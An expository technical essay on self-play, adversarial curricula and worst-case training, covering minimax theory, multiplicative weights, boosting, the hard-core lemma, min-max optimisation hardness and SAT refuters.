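# Self-play and adversarial curricula as generators of hard instances for learning agents

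## Average cases, worst cases and generators that look for failures

Self-play and adversarial curricula train a learning agent on cases that it currently handles badly. For example, a Go program plays thousands of games against earlier versions of itself. A neural network moves the walls of a simulated maze until a navigation agent gets lost. An evolutionary search mutates logical formulas and keeps the ones that take a formula-solving program longest. Each method chooses cases according to where the learner fails, whereas ordinary training draws them at random or from a fixed collection. These methods are used because ordinary training often produces agents that do very well on typical cases but fail on rare ones.

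The *learner* is the agent being trained. A finished program that no longer changes is usually called a *solver*. An *instance* is one case that either must handle, such as a formula, a map, a question or an opponent's strategy. A *level* is an instance that is a whole environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) define a level as one setting of the free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles, in a simulator that a developer supplies. A *generator* is anything that proposes instances. Dennis and colleagues define it as a function that takes the learner's current strategy and returns a probability distribution over levels, so the training distribution can change when the learner does. If the distribution keeps shifting toward instances on which the current learner does badly, the result is an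 *adversarial curriculum*.

### What an average leaves out

A solver that fails on 1 instance in 10,000 has an average success rate of 99.99%. A tester who draws 1,000 random instances has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and needs roughly 30,000 draws to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. If someone who knows a failing instance chooses the tests instead, the same solver's success rate drops to zero.

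Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a random tester needs at least 1/ε episodes, or full runs of the agent, to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. In one of their test cases, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and the median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000. A random test with a 95% chance of catching at least one fall would therefore have taken more episodes than training did.

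As an alternative to random testing, the researchers trained a network to predict how likely the agent was to fall from a given starting pose. The training data came from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell far more often and so supplied many more examples. The search drew a batch of starting poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. That took a median of 33 episodes, and the median reduction in episodes compared with random testing was about 3,100-fold. In a simulated driving task, the reduction was 198-fold. All the starting poses came from the distribution on which the agent had trained. The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Where that is false, the predictor directs the search to the wrong starting conditions.

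Rare failures matter even when no one is trying to cause them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that fails on 1 query in 10,000 would fail 100,000 times in a billion queries.

Average scores can also mislead people choosing between two systems. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on a data-extraction task with different random seeds, injecting faults into the data service. GPT-4o ranked fifth by mean score, but its worst score was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst score for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was 0.787, though it could score lower on seeds that weren't tested.

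Worst-case analysis is computer science's old alternative to averaging. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, defines it as judging an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. A good worst-case guarantee is about as strong as guarantees get, because the user need not know which inputs will turn up. Roughgarden describes the implicit model of data as "Murphy's Law", in which an adversary picks the instance knowing the algorithm. An adversarial curriculum builds such an adversary to generate instances for a learning agent.

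The drawback of worst-case analysis is that it is pessimistic. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty contrived inputs that make it take exponential time. The ellipsoid method has a polynomial worst-case guarantee for the same problems but cannot compete with simplex in practice. Roughgarden calls the Murphy's Law model "rather paranoid" outside security applications.

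Average-case analysis instead concerns typical inputs under a fixed probability distribution. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) illustrates the gap with graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same up to relabelling. Quick tests settle almost all pairs, but the authors knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that settles every pair. The simplex example is a warning for anyone training an agent, because a generator that searches for the worst case may well find the equivalent of Klee and Minty's inputs, and the learner will then train on problems nobody will ever pose.

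### Hardness relative to a solver

An instance is hard only relative to a solver. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) shows this by noting that, for any single instance, there is an algorithm that stores the answer and returns it at once. The paper therefore defines the hardness of an instance *for a given solver* as the processor time that the solver needs on a fixed machine. For a trained agent, the failure rate or the shortfall in score can serve as the measure instead. When several solvers are available, the paper uses the time of the fastest, so an instance counts as hard only if every solver in the set takes a long time to solve it, which is a stronger property but still depends on the set.

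One way to define hardness without naming a solver is to measure the length of the program needed. Ko, Orponen, Schöning and Watanabe introduced this idea in 1986 as *instance complexity*, and *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* develops it further. The instance complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that answers x correctly and never answers any other input wrongly, though it may decline to answer other inputs. A program that stores x with its answer always qualifies, so the instance complexity of x is at most the length of the shortest description of x, plus a constant. An instance is hard when no qualifying program is appreciably shorter than that. This gives theorists an intrinsic notion of hardness, but it is not much help in training because no algorithm can compute shortest descriptions in general.

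Learners can come close to the stored-answer algorithm in practice. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simple test that takes little compute, rerunning every starting pose from which an agent had fallen during training. One humanoid agent stayed up from all of those poses but still fell from others. It had learned those particular instances without overcoming the underlying weakness. A fixed list of hard instances therefore goes out of date as the learner improves, and a generator has to keep measuring hardness against the current learner.

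### The game between learner and generator

Game theory has useful terms for describing this contest. Suppose a robot must reach a goal in a building it has not seen. It can head straight for the goal or follow the wall, and the generator can build an open room or a maze. The entries below are invented success rates for the robot.

| | Open room | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Head straight for the goal | 0.9 | 0.3 |
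| Follow the wall | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning the generator loses whatever the robot gains, so higher entries are better for the robot and worse for the generator. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. The generator's best response to a robot that always heads straight is the maze, and the robot's best response to the maze is to follow the wall.

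A *randomised strategy* picks among the options at random, with fixed probabilities. If the robot heads straight one time in four and follows the wall otherwise, it succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 in the open room and 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6 in the maze. Knowing these odds doesn't help the generator, provided it can't see which option was picked. The generator can limit the robot's success probability to 0.6 by building each kind of level half the time. This pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*, since neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, and 0.6 is the *value* of the game.

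Without the lotteries, a robot that commits first can guarantee itself only 0.5 (by following the wall), while a generator that commits first can only hold the robot down to 0.7 (by building the maze). Von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising closes this gap in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

*Exploitability* is the distance between what a strategy should be able to secure and what its worst opponent leaves it. Write u(π, g) for the learner's expected payoff when it plays π and the generator plays g, and v for the value. Then

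exploitability(π) = v − min over g of u(π, g).

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. In the example, always heading straight has an exploitability of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, always following the wall has 0.1, and the equilibrium lottery has 0.

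If real buildings are open rooms 95% of the time, heading straight averages 0.87, following the wall 0.51 and the lottery 0.6. Heading straight has the best average but is also the most exploitable strategy. The lottery protects against exploitation, but its average is 27 percentage points lower. Whether that protection is worth the loss depends on whether buildings occur at their real frequencies or are picked by an adversary.

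In large games, exploitability is usually infeasible to compute exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that finding an exact best response requires searching the entire game tree, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker has around 10^160 decision points. So they freeze the agent, train an attacker against it and record how much the attacker wins. Up to sampling error, this gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. They also object that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time, even though the first program is clearly better. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training the attacker needed.

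### Three aims and three design choices

"Trained on hard cases" can describe work with quite different aims, one of which is faster learning. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The models matched the best test accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. This speedup is useful but has no bearing on the worst case. The selection rule gives no weight to questions the model always fails, which are the ones a worst-case guarantee would have to cover.

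Another aim is wider competence, meaning good performance on cases unlike those met in training. Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained racing agents on generated tracks against a population of opponents, then tested them on Formula 1 circuits not used in training. Success on those circuits is evidence of how an agent will perform on new tracks of roughly that kind, but not on a track designed to make that particular agent crash.

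The most demanding aim is to guarantee a worst case, meaning that no instance in a stated set brings the learner below a stated score. That takes a proof or an exhaustive check. A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the search. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that adapt training tasks to the learner. It gives their common objective as performance summed over a distribution of target tasks. This is an average, so a learner can raise it without improving its worst case.

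The designer of a generator makes three largely independent decisions, whatever the generator's aim. The first is what the generator may vary. Portelas and colleagues list starting states, reward functions, goals, environments and opponents, and count self-play as a curriculum over opponents. This decision also limits any claim of robustness, since a generator that can only move walls will never test a robot on a slippery floor.

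*DiscoGen* (2026) describes environment design as a game between an adversary that proposes tasks and a student that solves them, and lists several rewards in current use for the adversary. Dennis and colleagues found that an adversary rewarded for the student's failure tends to build mazes whose goal nobody can reach. They preferred to reward regret, which is roughly the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the student's own score.

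The remaining decision is how hard the generator searches for failures. In the humanoid experiment, with the same agent and starting poses, one search method needed about 110,000 episodes to find a fall and another needed 33.

### Where the contest can end

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, consider what happens when learners keep setting each other new challenges. In games with few strategies, they expect the learners to approach an equilibrium. In games structured like rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges may keep recurring. In very large games such as Go and chess, self-play seems to produce new strategies indefinitely.

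Even the robot's small table allows more than one outcome. If both sides settle on the equilibrium lotteries, no level can push the robot below 0.6, and it is robust in the full sense. If each side instead replies only to the other's latest move, the robot heads straight, the generator builds a maze, the robot follows the wall, the generator goes back to open rooms, and the robot heads straight again. Each step improves the mover's result against the current opponent, but after four steps both sides are back where they began.

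Or suppose the generator searches too weakly to ever find a maze. The robot then learns to head straight, scores 0.9 on everything the generator proposes, and appears fully trained by every measurement taken during training. The first attacker who can build a maze lowers its score to 0.3. For any method in this family, we need to ask whether it produces a robust learner, a contest that never ends, or protection only against attackers up to a certain strength.

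## What training against a worst-case generator guarantees in theory

The robot in the previous section had two strategies and faced two kinds of building. The same theory covers any finite sets of solvers and instances, and it yields a training procedure with a proven worst-case guarantee. The usual ways of training a neural network violate some of the proof's assumptions.

From here on, counting losses is easier than counting successes. Each solver has a loss between 0 and 1 on each instance, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The robot's equilibrium success rate of 0.6 becomes a loss of 0.4.

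### Solvers against distributions of instances

Write P for a lottery over solvers and Q for a probability distribution over instances. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then reads

min over P of (max over instances x of loss(P, x)) = max over Q of (min over solvers s of loss(s, Q)) = v.

On the left, the learner first commits to a lottery over solvers, and the generator then picks the worst instance for it. On the right, the generator commits to a distribution over instances before the learner picks the best single solver. The equality means that some lottery has an expected loss of at most v on every instance, and that for every distribution of instances, some single solver has an average loss of at most v.

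In 1977 Andrew Yao applied the theorem to algorithms. A randomised algorithm is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones. Yao's principle is that the best randomised algorithm, on its worst input, does exactly as well as the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of inputs. One direction is easy to prove. If every deterministic algorithm errs at least a third of the time on a particular distribution, so does every randomised algorithm, which must therefore err at least that often on some input. The University of Waterloo course notes *Minimax Principle* point out that people often use Yao's name for this direction alone. The full principle adds that a distribution as hard as the worst case always exists, though the notes also describe models of randomised computation where the equality fails.

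The hardest distribution also depends on how accurate the solver has to be. Ben-David and Blais (2020) point out in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* that a distribution that is as hard as possible for a solver allowed a moderate error rate might be trivial for one that only has to do slightly better than guessing. They prove that for yes-or-no functions, under many complexity measures, a single distribution can be hard at all error levels.

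Training on the hardest fixed distribution does not guarantee a robust learner. For the robot, that distribution is an even mixture of open rooms and mazes, on which always heading straight and always following the wall both succeed 60% of the time. A robot trained to perfection on this mixture may therefore end up always heading straight, which succeeds only 30% of the time in mazes. To produce a robust learner, the generator has to keep changing the distribution in response to what the learner does.

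### Raising the weight of failures

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, move the distribution by *multiplicative weights*, a procedure that they generalised from an earlier prediction algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth. With the weights on N instances, it runs as follows:

1. The generator gives every instance a weight of 1.
2. It presents instances with probability proportional to their weights.
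3. The learner returns a solver whose average loss on this distribution is at most v. The minimax theorem ensures that one exists.
4. The generator multiplies the weight of each instance by e^(η × loss), where η is a small positive number and the loss is the new solver's loss on that instance. Then it goes back to step 2.

Instances that the solver fails on gain weight relative to those it handles. An instance that successive solvers all fail on would soon dominate the distribution, and the learner would then have to solve it to keep its average loss down to v.

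The proof tracks the total weight. In each round, the total grows by a factor equal to the average of e^(η × loss) over the current distribution. The losses lie between 0 and 1 and average at most v, so an inequality due to Hoeffding caps this factor at e^(ηv + η²/8). The total starts at N, and after T rounds it is at most N × e^(T(ηv + η²/8)). Now take any one instance x, and let L(x) be the sum of the T solvers' losses on it. Its weight is e^(ηL(x)), which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

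L(x)/T ≤ v + ln N/(ηT) + η/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the last two terms equal, and the bound becomes

L(x)/T ≤ v + √(ln N / 2T), for every one of the N instances.

The left side is the expected loss on x of someone who keeps all T solvers and draws one at random.

Koehler (2026), in *Lecture 15*, derives this error term. Freund and Schapire's original one, √(2 ln N / T) + ln N / T, is looser. The sharper term leaves little room for improvement: *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that it matches a known lower bound on worst-case *cumulative regret*, which is the loss a player suffers in repeated play beyond that of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. (In this procedure the cumulative regret is the generator's, and it has nothing to do with the learner's regret on a level.)

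For 1,000 instances and an error of 0.1, about 345 rounds are enough, compared with about 1,500 under the original bound. An error of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many rounds, but doubling the number of instances N adds only about 35 rounds at an error of 0.1. A 10 by 10 maze where each cell is either wall or floor has 2^100 possible levels, roughly 10^30, and about 3,470 rounds would be enough for all of them at an error of 0.1.

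No one can run those rounds as described, because the generator would have to store and update 10^30 weights. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) shows that the number of calls to the learner grows with the logarithm of N, but the computation around each call grows with N.

A generator could instead search for a hard instance in each round, without keeping a table. Even a perfect search wouldn't fully solve the problem. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) considers games in which each player has N options and can look up a best response instantly. In the worst case, any algorithm still needs time of about √N to get reliably within 1/4 of the equilibrium value. For N = 2^100, that is about 2^50 steps, or 10^15. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) shows that the bound still holds, up to logarithmic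 factors, when the algorithm can also look up the value of any pair of strategies. Both results concern payoff tables with no exploitable pattern. Mazes presumably have plenty of pattern, since those that defeat the robot tend to resemble each other, and practical generators rely on this. But the search for hard instances is now the bottleneck, and the number of training rounds matters little.

### Three fallible solvers and a vote

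Suppose three solvers answer yes-or-no questions of three types, and each solver is always wrong on one type. The entries are losses.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solver B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solver C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An adversary can make any single solver fail every time. Drawing one of the three solvers at random gives an error probability of 1/3 on any question. This is the value of the game, because every solver errs with probability 1/3 against a generator that mixes the three question types equally. A majority vote of the three solvers never errs, since two of them are right on every question.

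The vote beats the value of the game because it combines the old solvers into a new one, while the game only allows choosing among the existing ones at random. If a randomly drawn solver errs less than half the time on every instance, then more than half of the solvers, weighted by their probabilities, are right on each instance, so the vote is right on every instance.

*Boosting* turns this observation into a training method. Freund and Schapire define a weak learner as an algorithm that, for any distribution over the instances, returns a solver with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, for some fixed γ > 0. If the reweighting procedure uses such a learner for T rounds, the fraction of solvers that err on any given instance is at most 1/2 − γ + √(ln N / (2T)). Once T exceeds ln N / (2γ²), this bound is below one half, so the majority vote is right on all N instances. For example, a learner that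 reaches 60% accuracy under any distribution over 1,000 instances yields a majority vote that is right on all of them after 346 rounds.

In the three-solver example, γ is 1/6 and the formula gives 20 rounds, but three are enough. If the learner starts with solver A, type 1 gains weight and A's error rises above 1/3, so the learner has to return B or C next. If it returns B, type 2 also gains weight, and only C still has an error below 1/3.

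The guarantee of perfection covers only the instances that carry weights. Freund and Schapire note that in practice these are a labelled training set, and that bounding the errors on other instances requires a separate statistical argument. Voting also suits some tasks better than others. If a robot's controllers vote on every step, the robot may follow a path that none of them would have produced alone.

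Boosting assumes that the learner can always do better than chance on the examples it is given. Impagliazzo's *hard-core lemma*, proved in 1995, describes what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose that, for some yes-or-no function, every circuit (a solver built from logic gates) with at most s gates errs on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. Although different circuits might err on quite different inputs, Impagliazzo proved that there is a single set of inputs on which all circuits below a certain size smaller than s do barely better than a coin toss. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) describes the function as looking random to small circuits on this hard set.

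Impagliazzo's hard-core set contained a fraction δ of all inputs. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) credits Holenstein with raising this to 2δ, and *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) explains why 2δ is the maximum. If circuits err on at least 1% of inputs, the hard core can contain 2% of inputs, because guessing on those is wrong half the time and so accounts for the full 1% of errors.

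*The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* (2024) credits Klivans and Servedio with connecting the lemma to boosting, of which it is the contrapositive. If there were no hard core, then for every large enough set of inputs, some small circuit would do better than guessing. Boosting could collect these circuits by reweighting the inputs, and their vote would be a circuit of size at most s with error below δ, contradicting the assumption that no such circuit exists. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) mentions a second proof, by Nisan, that uses the minimax theorem directly.

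So a learner that trains on its own failures either keeps beating chance, in which case a vote among its successive solvers removes the errors, or reaches a distribution on which it can only guess. The lemma requires the reweighting to spread its weight over a sizeable share of the inputs. Otherwise it could put all the weight on a single input, which a solver could handle by storing one answer.

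The claim that solvers "can only guess" applies to solvers of limited size. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* gives the smaller size as about sγ²/log(1/δ), where γ is now the permitted edge over guessing. For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the hard core is hard only for circuits several hundred times smaller than s. The paper proves that this reduction in size is unavoidable in almost all cases of interest. A larger solver may handle the same inputs easily, so this hardness also depends on the solver.

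### Testing the premises

The bound v + √(ln N / 2T) depends on four premises: the learner can always find a good answer to the current distribution, the generator finds the worst cases, the developer deploys the average of the learners, and the set of instances stays fixed.

If the learner falls short and its loss on each distribution is at most v + α, the same proof gives a final bound of v + α + √(ln N / 2T), so the shortfall adds only α to the bound. No theorem ensures that α is small for a large neural network, but developers can measure the network's loss on the current distribution and see whether it has stopped improving. The guarantee also weakens as v grows, and if the set includes a level that nobody can solve, v is 1 and the guarantee is empty. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses regret for this reason, though its guarantee also assumes that the players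 reach an equilibrium.

A weak generator is more dangerous because its failure goes unseen, as with the robot that never met a maze in training. Freund and Schapire also analyse the version in which the learner keeps weights over its strategies and the generator returns the single worst instance. If the generator's instance is always within β of the worst, the final bound rises by only β. But knowing β requires knowing the worst case, and a generator that could find the worst case would have a β of zero. When a neural network or an evolutionary search proposes the levels, there is usually no proof that they are always within β of the worst.

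The theorem covers a random draw from all T solvers, but in practice developers tend to skip this averaging and use the last network. Koehler illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that converged to a single "best" move would lose badly to an opponent who plays the counter to it. In such games the latest strategy can cycle while the average strategy converges. Averaging the parameters of 345 networks does not replace the random draw, because the resulting network may behave like none of them.

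Arora and colleagues show that if the learner gives its best reply in every round, the generator's distribution in at least one round is by itself nearly the hardest possible. The learner's individual replies have no similar guarantee, as the example of the robot that always heads straight showed.

Even a developer who keeps all T solvers gets a guarantee only about probabilities. If an attacker asks the same type of question ten times, and the developer picks one of the three solvers in the table at random each time, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 98%, a problem that the majority vote avoids.

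The bound applies only to instances in a fixed set. A simulator with a fixed list of parameters meets this condition as long as the agent stays in the simulator, but a generator that keeps producing new kinds of environment does not.

### Why neural networks are harder

Perhaps one could skip the averaging and look directly for a single network and a single level where neither the learner nor the generator gains by changing its own. The learner adjusts its continuous parameters x to lower a loss f(x, y), while the generator adjusts its continuous parameters y to raise it.

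Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) show in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that such a pair need not exist. Their example is f = (x − y)², with both numbers between 0 and 1. The learner gains by moving x onto y, and the generator gains by moving y away, so no pair is stable. Letting the generator randomize restores stability. If it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the learner's best reply is x = 1/2, and the loss is 1/4 in either case. This solution isn't available when the generator must choose a single level. For general smooth functions, even deciding whether an approximately stable pair exists is NP-hard.

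A weaker target is a pair at which neither side can gain more than ε by a small move. For small enough moves such a pair always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for either problem. An algorithm that can only query the objective f and its gradient at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, the precision 1/ε and two measures of how steep and how curved f can be. By contrast, simple gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

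The paper traces the gap to the paths that improving moves follow. When both players minimise the same function, every improving move lowers it, so no path can return to its starting point. When one player minimises and the other maximises, the value goes up and down, so a path can loop back to its start.

The 2020 hardness proof doesn't cover this setting. It needed joint constraints, where one side's permitted moves depend on the other's current position, but the walls that a generator may place don't depend on the robot's parameters. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each side has its own separate constraints. A few months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved an exponential lower bound on queries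 that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about PPAD.

Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that even when each side controls just one number, any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries that grows at least like 1/√ε. A hundredfold gain in precision raises this lower bound only tenfold. Exponential growth appears when there are many parameters, as in neural networks.

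Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that works for *every* smooth function, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy. They present it as a fundamental reason why adversarial systems are hard to train, which goes further than the theorem does. The functions in the proof are elaborate constructions that encode logic circuits, and nobody has shown that the loss of a maze-running robot is among the bad cases. The simplex method also takes exponential time on some inputs, but people use it routinely.

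The difficulty of the problem also depends on the generator. If the generator only reweights a fixed list of levels, the average loss is linear in the weights. Bernasconi and colleagues call this kind of problem nonconvex-concave, and a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a local solution. A generator that is itself a neural network lacks this advantage. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest another way around the difficulty, which is to accept solutions resembling correlated equilibria. Such a solution is a probability distribution over pairs of moves, so training again does not end with one network and one level.

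Even a local solution would provide only a weak form of robustness. Small changes to the current level would not make the robot do much worse, but it might still fail in a maze with a completely different layout.

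## How an algorithm can be made to reveal its own hard instances

The search for hard instances was the bottleneck in the last section. For one famous problem, though, an efficient search provably succeeds. Given the code of any fast program that fails to solve the problem, the search uses that program to find inputs on which it fails.

The problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and the solver must decide whether some assignment makes the formula true. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or q)" is satisfiable because setting q to true makes it true, while "p and not p" is unsatisfiable. A satisfying assignment is a *certificate*, since anyone can check it quickly by substituting its values into the formula. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-instances have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time,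 and P is the class of problems that a program can decide in polynomial time. SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and that a fast translation turns any question in NP into a SAT formula with the same answer.

In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved a result they first presented in 2005: if P differs from NP, then for every polynomial-time algorithm that tries to decide SAT, there is a polynomial-time procedure that finds formulas it gets wrong. The procedure outputs at most three formulas for each size n, and for infinitely many n the algorithm gets at least one of them wrong. Complexity theorists call such a procedure a *refuter*.

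### Turning the solver on itself

A solver B accepts a formula when it declares the formula satisfiable. One can encode the statement "B errs on some formula of length n" as a formula and give it to B. If the statement is true and B rejects it, B has made a mistake on the encoding itself. If B accepts, one can try to use B to find the formula of length n on which it errs.

The obstacle is that B might err only by accepting unsatisfiable formulas. Nobody knows of short certificates for unsatisfiability, so the statement may lie outside NP, and then no fast translation into SAT is available. Gutfreund and colleagues get around this by wrapping B in a search program S, which works as follows:

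1. S gives the formula to B. If B rejects it, S returns "no".
2. If B accepts, S sets the first variable to false and then to true, and gives both resulting formulas to B. A satisfiable formula stays satisfiable under at least one of the two settings. So if B rejects both, it is wrong about at least one of the three formulas, and S returns all three as an error.
3. Otherwise S keeps a setting that B accepts and repeats step 2 with the next variable.
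4. Once every variable has a value, S checks the assignment. If it works, S returns "yes" and the assignment. If it doesn't, B has accepted a formula that is plainly false, and S returns that formula as an error.

Setting p to either true or false reduces "(p or q) and (not p or q)" to "q". A solver that accepts the original formula and rejects "q" must therefore be wrong about one of them. S is never wrong when it returns "yes", because it has checked the assignment.

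Now let F be the statement "there is a satisfiable formula x of length n for which S finds no satisfying assignment". This statement is in NP. Its certificate is x together with an assignment that satisfies x, and a checker can plug in the assignment and run S on x, all in polynomial time. The standard translation turns F into an ordinary SAT formula. If F is true, running S on that formula leads to one of three results:

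- **S returns an error.** The formulas it returns include one that B gets wrong.
- **S returns "no".** B has rejected F, which is satisfiable, so F is itself a formula that B gets wrong.
- **S returns "yes".** The assignment spells out a satisfiable formula x that S cannot solve. The refuter then runs S on x. Since S can't succeed there, either it returns an error, or B has rejected x and is wrong about it.

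For example, a solver that rejects every formula is wrong about F itself. If the solver accepts every formula, S ends up with an arbitrary assignment that usually doesn't satisfy F, so the solver has accepted a formula that is plainly false.

We still need to show that F is true for infinitely many n. S runs in polynomial time, so if P differs from NP, S must miss some satisfiable formulas. If S missed them at only finitely many sizes, a programmer could store the right answers for those sizes in a table, and the repaired program would solve SAT in polynomial time.

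Gutfreund and colleagues add that the refuter doesn't really depend on P differing from NP. If the two were equal, a correct fast solver would exist, and one could use it to find formulas that B gets wrong. The assumption that they differ matters because it ensures that every fast solver fails on some formulas.

Nobody has yet proved the assumption, despite recent progress on related questions. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that SAT solvers need time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, even when each clause contains only three variables. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes time 2^(n log log n/√log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. That is still slower than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. Anthropic's November proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart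 of P ≠ NP, doesn't settle it either, because circuits limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary circuits, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

### What the refuter costs

Against a solver that takes time n^a, the refuter takes time n^(d·a²) for some constant d. The square appears because F has to describe the solver's whole computation, which makes it about n^a symbols long, and the refuter then runs the solver on F. If the solver needs n² steps and n is 1,000, F would have a million symbols even if the translation added no overhead. A single run of the solver on F would then take 10^12 steps, compared with 10^6 on a formula of length 1,000. The method counts as efficient in theory but is poorly suited to testing real software.

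The refuter also needs the solver's code to write F, although Gutfreund and colleagues credit Atserias with a 2006 variant for solvers that are small circuits, which only needs to query the circuit. All these results concern formulas of unlimited length. A neural network with a fixed input size has only finitely many possible inputs, so a theorem about infinitely many sizes guarantees nothing about it.

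The theorem doesn't identify the sizes at which the refuter works. At other sizes F may be false, and the solver is then right to reject it. Someone who sees the solver reject F therefore can't tell whether the refuter has succeeded without solving F.

Adam Smith therefore suggested looking for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs both a satisfiable formula that the solver rejects and an assignment that satisfies it, so that anyone can confirm the failure. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) built one in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, assuming only that P differs from NP. They changed F so that once the solver fails at some size, the corresponding statements for larger sizes are also true. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment for one of these, that assignment contains a failure and its proof. If the solver keeps rejecting them, the procedure eventually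 reaches sizes large enough that it can assemble a satisfying assignment itself from the smaller formulas.

### Hard for one solver, or hard for all

The refuter's formulas are hard for the solver whose code it received, but a different solver, or a patched version of the same one, may solve them easily. If P differs from NP, the patched solver still fails on some formulas because it runs in polynomial time, and the refuter can be run on it to find them. Under the same assumption, a polynomial-time learner that trains on the SAT formulas it fails will always have more of them to train on.

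The theorem also rules out what Gutfreund and colleagues call "Super-Heuristica", a world in which NP is hard in the worst case, yet each NP problem has a single heuristic that does well on every distribution that a polynomial-time sampler can produce. For a deterministic solver, a sampler can run the refuter and pick at random among at most six formulas, so the solver errs at least a sixth of the time at infinitely many sizes. For randomised solvers, Vereshchagin raised the guaranteed error rate from about 1/6 to about 1/3 in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*.

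The theorem leaves open the weaker possibility that every samplable distribution has its own good solver. Ruling that out would take one fixed distribution that is hard for all polynomial-time solvers, including those designed for that distribution and allowed more time than the sampler. Cryptography needs this kind of hardness because an attacker may work far longer to break a code than its user does to apply it. Gutfreund and colleagues doubt that their technique can produce such a distribution, since their sampler has to run the solver.

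Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that if uniformly random inputs are easy for every problem in NP, then so are inputs from any samplable distribution, as the survey *Average-Case Complexity* explains. Clever sampling therefore gains little. It may produce harder SAT formulas than uniform sampling does, but only if some other NP problem is already hard on uniform inputs. This is compatible with the refuter because the refuter is given the solver before it chooses any formula, whereas Impagliazzo and Levin's sampler is fixed first and solvers can adapt to it.

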